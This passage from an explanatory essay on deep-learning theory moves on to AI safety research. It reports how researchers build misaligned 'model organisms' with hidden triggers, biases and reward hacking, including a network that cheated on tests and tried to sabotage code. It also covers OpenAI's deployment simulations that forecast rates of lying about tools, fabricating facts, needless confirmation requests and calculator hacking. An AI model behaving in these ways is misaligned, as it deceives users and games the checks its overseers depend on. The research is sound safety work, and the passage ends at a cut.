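Keeping only the first correction is enough to restore feature learning, and the equations are still solvable. Roberts and Yaida find that the ratio of depth to width determines how well this works. In a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units, the ratio is 0.01, so the first correction is of the order of 1 per cent and the next is about a hundred times smaller. If the depth greatly exceeds the width, the corrections don't shrink and the method fails. This is a good example of adding detail in stages, because the modeller can use the ratio to decide when to stop.

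### Infinitely small steps

The equations for the deep linear network describe training as a continuous change in the weights. Real training changes the weights in discrete steps, and the size of those steps can affect which weights the network ends up with.

If a single weight $\theta$ has the bowl-shaped loss $\lambda\theta^2/2$, each training step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature, or how sharply the bowl bends. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight jumps from side to side but approaches the bottom. With a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5 and each jump is larger than the last. Training is stable only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. A model with infinitely small steps has no such limit, and its weight slides to the bottom in both cases.

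Real networks move towards this limit in practice. When researchers train a network on its full dataset at every step, the curvature in the sharpest direction typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there, a state called the edge of stability. A modeller can include this behaviour by adding a penalty on curvature to the smooth equations. Simon and colleagues describe a 2025 result in which this combination closely predicts the whole course of training for several learning algorithms. Training more often uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and similar results for that kind of training so far cover only special cases.

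### Toy models that stay nonlinear

Some phenomena disappear if a modeller removes either kind of nonlinearity. One is superposition, which the small Anthropic networks mentioned in the first section were built to study.

Suppose a network has to pass three features through two hidden units, and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane formed by the two units, with the directions 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, it measures how far the combined signal points in that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. If only one feature is present, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so all three are right. If two are present, each of those two reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their signals cancel out and all three readings are 0.

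Superposition therefore works well when features are rare. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. A network that gives one unit to each of two features and always reports the third as absent has an average squared error of $p$. When features are present 5 per cent of the time, the error is 0.004 with superposition and 0.05 without it. When they are present 80 per cent of the time, the error is 1.7 with superposition and 0.8 without it. Superposition depends on the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step, the network is linear, and a linear network with two hidden units learns only the two strongest components of its task, as Saxe and colleagues describe.

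The toy model suggests that a large network may contain many more features than units, with each feature present only occasionally. Anthropic researchers later looked for such features in a small language model and then in one of the company's commercial models, and extracted many more interpretable features than there were units. This supports the toy model's main idea, but the researchers chose a search method that assumes features are rare and correspond to directions. Simon and colleagues include both among the assumptions a theory of training should examine. The evenly spaced directions probably occur only in toy models with independent, equally common features, since studies of trained networks have linked the arrangement of features to correlations in the data. Superposition is also one of several proposed explanations of why loss falls so regularly as networks grow.

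Other nonlinear toy models simplify the data. One group has many random inputs, but the right answer depends on only a few combinations of them. Theorists have proved that nonlinear networks can learn such tasks from fewer examples than methods with a fixed kernel, because the weights grow in the directions that affect the answer. The lazy model can't show this advantage of feature learning. Simon and colleagues say that each of these toy models captures one part of nonlinear learning and that nobody has yet combined them into a general model.

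### Small runs as stand-ins for large ones

Small proxy networks can also help a developer choose settings other than the data mixture. They share almost every feature of the large network except its size, but size affects which settings work best, so the developer has to allow for the difference.

The learning rate is the best understood case. In tests on text from Wikipedia, the best learning rate fell as networks got wider. If it were inversely proportional to width, a developer who found that 0.01 was best at a width of 256 and used it at 8,192 would be setting it 32 times too high. The training might fail, and the developer might wrongly blame the architecture.

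Theorists solved much of this problem by studying infinitely wide networks that can learn features. They worked out how the starting weights and learning rates in each part of a network should change with width so that features change at the same pace at any width. This scheme is called the maximal update parameterization. In the Wikipedia tests, it keeps the best base learning rate nearly constant as width changes, so developers can find that rate on a small network and use it on a large one. The theory only guarantees this for very wide networks. Simon and colleagues note that the scheme works better at practical widths than the theory explains, apparently because a few important statistics settle quickly as width increases.

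Small runs often use smaller batches too. For the simplest learning rule, a developer who makes the batch four times as large should make the learning rate four times as large and take a quarter as many steps. For rules that adapt the step to each weight, the learning rate should, in theory, only double. The amount of data should also grow with the network. If a developer trains every network on the same fixed dataset, the largest ones may memorise it, and the results won't show how loss falls when data and size increase together.

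With these precautions, loss often follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. But some of the loss on text is unavoidable, because nobody can always predict the next word. If the developer's power law leaves out this unavoidable loss, its small errors at the sizes tested become large at bigger sizes.

Suppose the loss is 2.5 with $10^8$ parameters and 2.1 with $10^9$. No network can get the loss below 1.7, and the part above this floor halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, here from 0.8 to 0.4. A developer who doesn't know about the floor sees that the loss was multiplied by 0.84 and expects the same from each further tenfold increase. For $10^{11}$ parameters, the developer predicts a loss of $2.1 \times 0.84^2 = 1.48$, which is below the floor. The true loss is $1.7 + 0.1 = 1.8$.

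The same example shows how a ranking can reverse. Call this data mixture B, and suppose that mixture A has a higher floor of 1.9 but starts only 0.5 above it:

| Parameters | Loss with A | Loss with B | Prediction for B without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| $10^9$ | 2.15 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| $10^{10}$ | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.76 |
| $10^{11}$ | 1.96 | 1.80 | 1.48 |

A developer who compares the mixtures only at $10^8$ parameters will choose A, which is worse at every larger size in the table. Testing at two sizes is enough to reveal the reversal but not to find the floor, because a power law with no floor fits any two points exactly.

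The developer needs a third size, which can be smaller. With $10^7$ parameters, mixture B has a loss of 3.3, while the law without a floor implies 2.98. That difference is large and the run takes very little compute, but the comparison only works if such a small network still follows the same pattern. Locating the floor exactly is harder. If the developer uses $10^8$, $10^9$ and $10^{10}$ parameters and the last measurement is wrong by 0.01 in either direction, the estimated floor moves from 1.70 to 1.66 or 1.74. The developer should therefore report a range for the large network and check the forecast against each new size before training the next.

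Simon and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably predict from the data and architecture how steeply the loss will fall, although there has been some recent progress.

### Do toys work for the same reasons?

The common criticism of toy models, that they may work for different reasons than real systems, applies to models of training too. Roberts and Yaida complain that theorists often make assumptions so unrealistic that their conclusions are irrelevant to networks as people use them. The history of lazy training supports this complaint. The theory correctly showed that very wide networks could reach zero loss on their training data, but the tests on photographs made it unlikely that the theory also explained why practical networks do so well. In their workshop report, Sagun and colleagues accept that the lazy limit may not capture reality, but defend work on it as a starting point from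 which theorists can move back towards practical cases, as Roberts and Yaida do with their corrections.

The problem can arise even within one toy model. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses teacher and student networks to study how loss falls with network depth. When all the teacher's layers share the same weights, the student's layers act like steps in a numerical approximation of a smooth curve, and after enough training most of the loss comes from having too few steps. Early in training, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, but the paper attributes that pattern in this toy model to imperfect training. Someone who saw the same pattern in a large network could therefore be wrong to conclude that its layers were approximating a smooth curve, since unfinished training might also produce it.

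Liu's method of building intermediate versions between the toy and the real network can help find such differences. Another good test is to change the supposed cause in the real network. The deep linear network learns strong components first if its weights start small, but this order disappears if they start large and the starting output is subtracted. If the order in a nonlinear network changes in the same way, the two probably share a cause; otherwise, the resemblance may be a coincidence. The evidence so far favours a shared cause, because feature-learning networks often do learn one component after another when their starting weights are very small. But in theory, deeper networks and noisier training also strengthen this tendency, so small starting weights may not be the only cause in a given network.

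### The case for a theory of training

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, argues that physicists can explain systems with huge numbers of parts only because few of the possible interactions between the parts matter. A system of 100 parts would have about $10^{30}$ interactions to measure if every group of parts could interact in its own way, but 4,950 if parts interact only in pairs. Roberts expects a similar sparseness in neural networks, because a network trained on data with no structure could do no better than memorise it.

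Simon and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They say it will predict overall quantities such as loss instead of following every weight. Besides the solvable models, limits and laws described above, they cite results that hold across very different networks. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same noise. When this happens, the architectural differences don't affect the pictures much, and a modeller can leave them out. They admit that the evidence is less clear for what happens inside networks, where the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

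One objection is that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that far more people now work on the problem. These are reasons to keep trying, but not evidence that a theory exists. They have a better answer to the objection that solvable models are too primitive to explain a large language model. They agree that a complete explanation will take a long time, but say that partial theories are already useful. The learning-rate result is the most convincing example, because it started from an idealization that is false of every real network and led to a prediction that engineers can check before they spend money on a large run.

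Much of the programme also depends on an unproven belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid gives a better forecast but takes more computation. If the hypothesis is right, being finite generally makes a network perform worse but reduces the computation it needs. Researchers could refute it by showing that finite size has some general benefit they can't get any other way.

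Even a successful theory of this kind would leave out much of what people want to know about AI systems. Simon and colleagues compare the theory to physics, and the study of a network's personality and goals to psychology. The theory might predict a language model's loss to two decimal places without showing whether the model will deceive its users, so researchers who study deception often work with networks they have trained to misbehave.

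## Building a misaligned network to study

Researchers call these networks, deliberately built to misbehave, model organisms, a term from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists treat model organisms as experimental tools, while philosophers have asked how they represent other systems. A misaligned network built for study is both a tool for testing safety methods and a representation of networks that might come to misbehave without anyone intending it.

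Researchers build these networks because they seldom know what is wrong with a real one. Suppose an inspector examines the shop's service agent and finds nothing. Either the agent has no hidden habits or the inspector missed one, and the shop can't tell which. But if a researcher trains a copy of the network to approve any refund when the customer mentions a lawyer, the researcher knows what the hidden habit is and can count how many inspectors find it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give the same reason for using model organisms and add that it is hard to control for other differences in naturally misaligned networks.

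How closely the organism must resemble a real network depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) says that a constructed organism should behave like the real case so that researchers can learn about it, but that it needn't be a hard case for safety measures. The paper's "natural organisms" instead help researchers understand how training pipelines go wrong.

### Checking more than the behaviour

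Training a network to misbehave can also damage it in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects. All of them measured how often the network showed the target behaviour, but none fully measured the quality of its ordinary conversation. The paper proposes three criteria: the target behaviour is present, general ability is intact, and the network's text and activations look natural.

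The first criterion is that the behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise. One of the model organisms chooses a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. To pass, it had to choose that diagnosis in at least 75 per cent of test cases about women and at most 5 per cent of cases about men. Without the limit on cases about men, a network that diagnosed everyone with rheumatoid arthritis would pass.

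They measure the other two criteria against the base network, which is the network before anyone installed the behaviour:

| Property | Measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | Organism's result divided by the base network's |
| Chat quality | A language model's marks for answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks | Organism's result divided by the base network's |
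| Natural reasoning | $d$, the share of solutions to maths problems for which a language model correctly says whether the organism or the base network wrote them | $2(1-d)$ |
| Natural activations | $a$, the share of words decoded from the organism's activations that relate to the installed behaviour | $1-a$ |

Each score has a maximum of 1, which means the network is indistinguishable from the base network on that measure. For natural reasoning, the judge sees only problems that both networks solved, so it has to tell the networks apart by style. If it can only guess, $d$ is 0.5 and the score is 1.

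To measure natural activations, Wang and colleagues run both networks on the first few words of 10,000 web pages and subtract one network's average activations from the other's. They decode the difference into 100 candidate words. For one organism with false beliefs about baking, about 25 of the 100 words were related to baking, although the web pages covered many subjects. Its score was therefore about 0.75. An inspector could have guessed from the words alone that the organism's false beliefs were about baking.

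### Eighty organisms that give advice on cars

Wang and colleagues first applied these checks to 80 published organisms from a collection called Pando. Each organism reads a description of a car and answers yes or no on whether to buy it, following a hidden rule with up to four levels of questions. One rule, for example, accepts every car made in 2010 or earlier. Pando's developers trained the organisms with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a network to reproduce given answers. They used 100,000 one-word answers.

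On average, the organisms had 85.7 per cent of the base network's chat quality and scored 46.7 per cent for natural reasoning, which means the judge identified the author correctly about 77 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues then installed the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a network on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The new organisms followed their rules just as reliably, and the judge was right only about 55 per cent of the time.

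Wang and colleagues tested whether the damage affects what researchers conclude about their tools. They tried to recover each rule with nine methods, most of which gave a language model ten of the organism's decisions plus the output of an interpretability tool. One tool, the logit lens, converts the activations partway through a network into words as if they were its final output. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the four scores accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Seven other methods showed no reliable relationship, and the result for the ninth was no longer significant when one organism was removed.

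A simpler comparison among the original 80 organisms would have been misleading. Those with better general knowledge were easier to investigate with most of the methods, but this was also true of a method that used only the ten decisions, which general knowledge can't affect once an organism follows its rule. The rules explained the relationship, because a simple rule is easier to guess and installing it also does less damage. The relationship disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for how simple each rule was.

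### How the training recipe changes the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of the training recipe more directly. They used seven recipes to make 61 organisms, each a small network with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing submarines into military topics. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

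The most realistic recipe altered part of the data in an open network's original preference-training stage to favour the quirk. The other recipes added the quirk after normal training had finished. Szablewski and colleagues then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations. For every quirk, the oracle did worst or second worst on the networks made with the most realistic recipe.

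A cheaper method made the quirks even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained clean "student" networks of a different type, each on one organism's answers. The students showed the quirk about as often as the original organisms, but on average the oracle identified it only 16.3 per cent of the time in the students, compared with 41.1 per cent in the organisms. This may be because the organisms' training data were written in an unnatural style that left traces, whereas the students' training data contained the quirk only in ordinary answers.

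Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these organisms and found that the logit lens revealed an organism's quirk better the closer the organism stayed to its base network. This seems to contradict the expectation that a less damaged organism would hide its quirk better. How well the lens revealed the quirk had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with natural reasoning, where 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly.

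The correlation of 0.76 supports only a narrow conclusion. With so few organisms, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.92. Most of the correlation also comes from the training method, since organisms made with DPO both kept more of their knowledge and had more readable activations. There was no such correlation with the activation oracle. The two papers are compatible because the realistic organisms were hard for the oracle, while preference training in general made quirks easier to read with the logit lens.

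A ranking of tools based on one training recipe may therefore reverse with another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made in many different ways. This is robustness analysis with the training recipe as the doubtful assumption.

### Three recommendations for training

Wang and colleagues recommend using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, not mixing in ordinary chat data without a specific reason, and merging the trained network partway back into its base. They tested this advice by installing three biases in an 8-billion-parameter network. One type of organism had the arthritis bias, another preferred aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third preferred low doses for Asian patients. Training specified only which answer to choose, so any reasoning the organisms wrote came from the base network's existing tendencies.

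To merge two networks, a researcher averages their weights:

$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the trained organism, and $q = 0$ gives the base network. If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.60 after training, $q = 0.8$ gives 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58. In one organism with the age bias, the behaviour was as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as in the fully trained network, and its frequency fell below the required 60 per cent only when $q$ was 0.6 or less. As $q$ decreased, medical accuracy and natural reasoning moved back towards the base network's level.

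Of 603 candidate organisms, 163 showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. These are their average scores for resemblance to the base, including a fifth score for medical accuracy:

| Recipe | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| Supervised, with chat data | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.940 |
| DPO | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
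| DPO, with chat data | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| DPO, then merged | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.983 |

The evidence is strongest for DPO. With supervised fine-tuning, the organisms lost much more of their medical accuracy than with DPO for all three biases. Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO does less damage because it penalises departures from the base network, but adding a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning didn't help, so the reason remains unclear. Plain DPO usually failed to install the age and race biases until they added a term that directly rewards the preferred answer.

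Whether to mix in chat data depends more on the purpose. Other researchers had recommended it to hide traces in the activations, but there were hardly any here. Chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the organisms copied its formatting. With one set of chat data, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning contained bullet points, compared with 1.5 per cent for the base network. But for the age bias, DPO organisms trained with chat data kept more of their medical accuracy (0.935, compared with 0.875 without it). A researcher who needs medical accuracy more than natural reasoning might reasonably include it.

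Merging gave the highest average each time, but for race and gender the gain over DPO was within the margin of error. Too much merging also weakens the behaviour. Of the merged candidates, 58 of 315 passed the test for the bias, compared with 34 of 72 for DPO alone, though the merged set included low values of $q$ by design.

### Looking for the installed biases

Wang and colleagues then had a language model investigate all 163 organisms. It saw ten of each organism's answers, could ask more questions, and in some runs had an interpretability tool. A judge scored the model's description of each organism's bias from 1 to 5.

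The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest, largely because the organisms revealed some biases more often than others in their written reasoning. When they chose the biased answer, their reasoning openly used the patient's race 79 per cent of the time, sex 44 per cent and age only 9 per cent. Interpretability tools helped with the race bias, which the investigator needed the least help to find. One tool, which pushes a network's activations towards honesty, made the results worse for the age bias. It caused an organism to mention lithium in a case that didn't involve it, and in one run the investigator spent all its remaining effort on a supposed preference for lithium and never tested the patient's age.

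How closely an organism resembled the base network was related to how visible its bias was, but the direction varied. Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Racial bias was more visible in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), while gender and age biases were less visible in those with better chat quality (−0.40 and −0.49). They conclude that their scores predict what an audit will find. This is true within each bias, but someone with a new kind of organism couldn't know in advance whether a higher score would make the behaviour easier or harder to find.

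### Would a naturally misaligned network resemble its base?

Wang and colleagues openly assume that a realistic organism generally writes and activates like its base network, and all of these scores depend on that assumption. The base network would score perfectly on everything except the behaviour, so merging towards it tends to raise the scores almost by definition. The scores measure collateral damage well, but they measure realism only if the assumption holds.

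The realistic organisms of Szablewski and colleagues give it some support. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the judge could tell the organisms' reasoning from the ordinary network's only 51 per cent of the time, and their activations revealed almost nothing. But their quirks were harmless and came from altered preference data. Misalignment could also arise when a network learns bad behaviour on its own because that behaviour is rewarded.

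A network is reward hacking when it finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Africa and Mani include a reward-hacking organism, but they made it by fine-tuning on examples of cheating, such as writing code that returns only the answers the tests check for. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary training. They gave a pretrained network information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, rewarding it for passing the tests. The network learned to cheat and went on to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including trying to sabotage code. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

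A network like this could fail or pass the resemblance test for the wrong reasons. Long training on programming would probably change its style and abilities even if it never cheated, so it might look unnatural next to its base. But the test uses exams, conversations and maths problems, and a network that misbehaves mainly as an agent might look normal in all of them. A better comparison would be a second network trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. Any difference between the two would then come from the cheating, since both had the same programming practice.

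Even this experiment was partly contrived, since the researchers supplied the information about cheating. But the network learned its behaviour from rewards instead of copying it from examples, and that may affect how well safety methods work. Africa and Mani found that consistency training, which trains a network to agree with itself, usually reduced reward hacking in their organisms. They think it suppresses behaviours that are easily disrupted and strengthens stable ones. If cheating learned through rewards across many tasks is more stable, consistency training could make it worse.

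### What contrived organisms can still show

Some published organisms are damaged in ways that make them poor stand-ins for any network a company would release. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the organisms it tested had less coherent preferences than their base networks and were worse at following instructions. Some had learned their behaviour from documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 answers from these organisms, 15.2 per cent mentioned the system or its fictional developer, and of 300 such answers, 41 per cent had no connection with the question. An inspector who finds a hidden behaviour through these mentions has learned little about how to find one in a network that was not trained on such documents.

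Other evidence in the post is weaker. One organism stopped using its reasoning format properly in nearly half its answers, but a developer of that collection replied that they had trained it without reasoning, which probably explains the failure. Another commenter pointed out that we should expect an organism trained to flatter or write poetically to follow instructions less exactly.

Developers can also repair some of this damage. An early organism, trained on insecure computer code, gave misaligned answers to 6 per cent of unrelated questions and incoherent answers to 33 per cent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks on harmful advice in plain text. Those networks gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 per cent of the time and incoherent answers less than 1 per cent of the time.

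An unrealistic organism may even be better for testing a safety measure. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes realism from severity, which is how strongly and reliably the organism misbehaves. A measure that controls a nearly worst-case organism should also control milder ones, but this argument fails if the severe organism is easier to detect.

Contrived organisms are also useful for refuting general claims. Africa and Mani applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 organisms. Reward hacking usually decreased, but every method increased sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) more often than it reduced it. This shows that consistency training isn't always harmless, even if the organisms aren't typical. It doesn't show how often the training would harm a commercial network, just as Schelling's model couldn't show what had caused segregation in Chicago.

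Model organisms also allow comparisons in which only one thing changes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small network, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three organisms. Replacing the outputs of each organism's top five heads with those of the base network cut misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial organism, while replacing random heads made little difference. The drop in the medical organism was smaller, from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent. The final test used only nine questions, and all three organisms had the same base and nearly the same training, so the shared heads might reflect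 that common setup.

Knowing an organism's motives would also be useful. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) reports behavioural tests that couldn't distinguish a network that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to pursue another goal. Researchers could try to build one organism of each kind and check whether a proposed test can tell them apart. If it can't, they have little reason to trust it on a network whose motives are unknown.

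## Simulating deployment before release

Developers can use model organisms to test whether a safety measure works against a known fault, but not to estimate how often a new network will misbehave once people use it. They usually study this with difficult prompts, which they write themselves or take from conversations where an earlier network misbehaved. Most real conversations put far less pressure on a network, so the failure rate on difficult prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

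In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed real conversations instead. They wanted to forecast how often the company's next network would misbehave in ChatGPT.

### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current network, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
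2. Let the unreleased network write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind, count the replies that a grader flags. The grader is a language model with fixed instructions, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new network's real conversations and compare the rates.

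If the shop's developer replayed 10,000 customer messages and the new service agent wrongly approved 40 refunds, the forecast would be 0.4 per cent.

Williams and colleagues simulate nothing after the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. Stopping there also spares them from simulating a user, which is hard to do well, as Chen's overly willing customers showed. But they can't detect failures that take several exchanges to develop. The shop would see how the new agent answers a complaint, but not how customers change their story after a refusal.

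The people in the replayed conversations were also talking to the old network, and might bring different tasks to a more capable one. Nobody can collect real conversations with a network before its release, so the researchers accept this mismatch and measure its effect afterwards.

The simulation also leaves out much of the outside world. A network with tools may read files, search the web or change a database, and it can be impossible to recreate all of these as they were at the time. An unreleased network connected to the live systems could leak data or do damage during the test. The researchers also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, as well as business accounts and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, so their forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT.

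### How accurate the forecasts were

The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four networks in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about a tool's results. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

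These are six of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
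| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the network uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across all three networks and 20 behaviours. This was measured on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

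The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are common in every network and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives a correlation of about 0.87.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing adversarial prompts, which were taken from conversations where earlier networks had misbehaved and cover only nine of the behaviours. For those nine, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one network to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

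The simulation's advantage over the prompts is real but rests on few cases. The prompts were wrong six times, and three of those were on extremism, where they had produced no failures in any of the networks and so couldn't show a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and the prompts in 7.

To predict whether a rate will rise or fall, the researchers compare the two models' simulated rates, so errors that affect both can cancel out. For harassment, the simulated rate barely changed, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate rose only slightly, from 56.0 to 63.4. A developer who compared GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected a large fall.

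The simulation did not do better overall than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result:

$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$

Here $p$ is the forecast rate, $N$ is the number of real replies and $K$ is the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Errors on common behaviours affect the score most, and three behaviours account for about nine tenths of the net difference. The simulation's forecasts scored worse for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and its better score for lying about tools did not make up for this.

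The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably considers the large changes the most important to get right, but the old rate is bound to predict those badly, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Developers can see in advance where the simulation disagrees with the old rate. For six behaviours, the forecast was roughly half the old rate or less, or at least double it. Four of them then moved in the forecast direction, while fabricated facts and calculator hacking moved the other way. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the forecast rate is not yet reliable.

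The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody is tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight.

### Where the largest error came from

The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Either the old conversations gave the network fewer occasions for the behaviour, or the simulated environment differed from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes with another replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

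$\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{replay of own conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay of own conversations}}{\text{forecast}}$

1. The first ratio on the right compares the same network on the same kind of conversations, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the environment.
2. The second ratio compares two replays in the same environment, so any difference comes from the conversations.
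3. For all 20 behaviours, the error from the conversations was at most about 2.5 times.
4. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for an error of at least 21/2.5, or about 8 times.

The forecast would have been within a factor of 2.5 of the real rate if the simulated environment had been exactly right. Using exactly the right conversations instead could have raised it to at most 1.7 × 2.5 = 4.3, which still misses nearly nine tenths of the cases.

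This makes sense for calculator hacking. The conversation only has to contain a question that involves a sum, and old and new conversations both contain plenty of those. But the behaviour is a misuse of a tool, so it may depend heavily on how the tool works. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they ran the network through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. Using more recent conversations might reduce the smaller error.

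The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast is right by luck. Developers can look for environment errors before a release by replaying the current network on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its known real rates.

### Simulating the tools

Tools that depend on the outside world remain a problem even with better software. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files the agent changed earlier. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They took tasks the agent had originally done with GPT-5.4, replayed them with GPT-5.5, and had another language model simulate the results of the tool calls.

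They gave this tool simulator four kinds of help:

- The original record. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a failed connection.
- The program's files as they were at the time, in an isolated copy where the simulator can run commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

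A language model judged realism. It was shown the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The "realism win rate" is how often it picked the simulated ending. The rate was 11.6 per cent without the extra help and 49.5 per cent with all four kinds of help, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each addition helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

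This is a good case for adding detail, though the measure has limits. GPT-5.4 served as both tool simulator and judge, so the judge might overlook the simulator's typical mistakes. A tool result can also look realistic and be wrong. Stronger evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, where OpenAI found rates of misbehaviour just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The original record helps less when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, and developers may most need to see those cases.

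### Nubank's simulated customers

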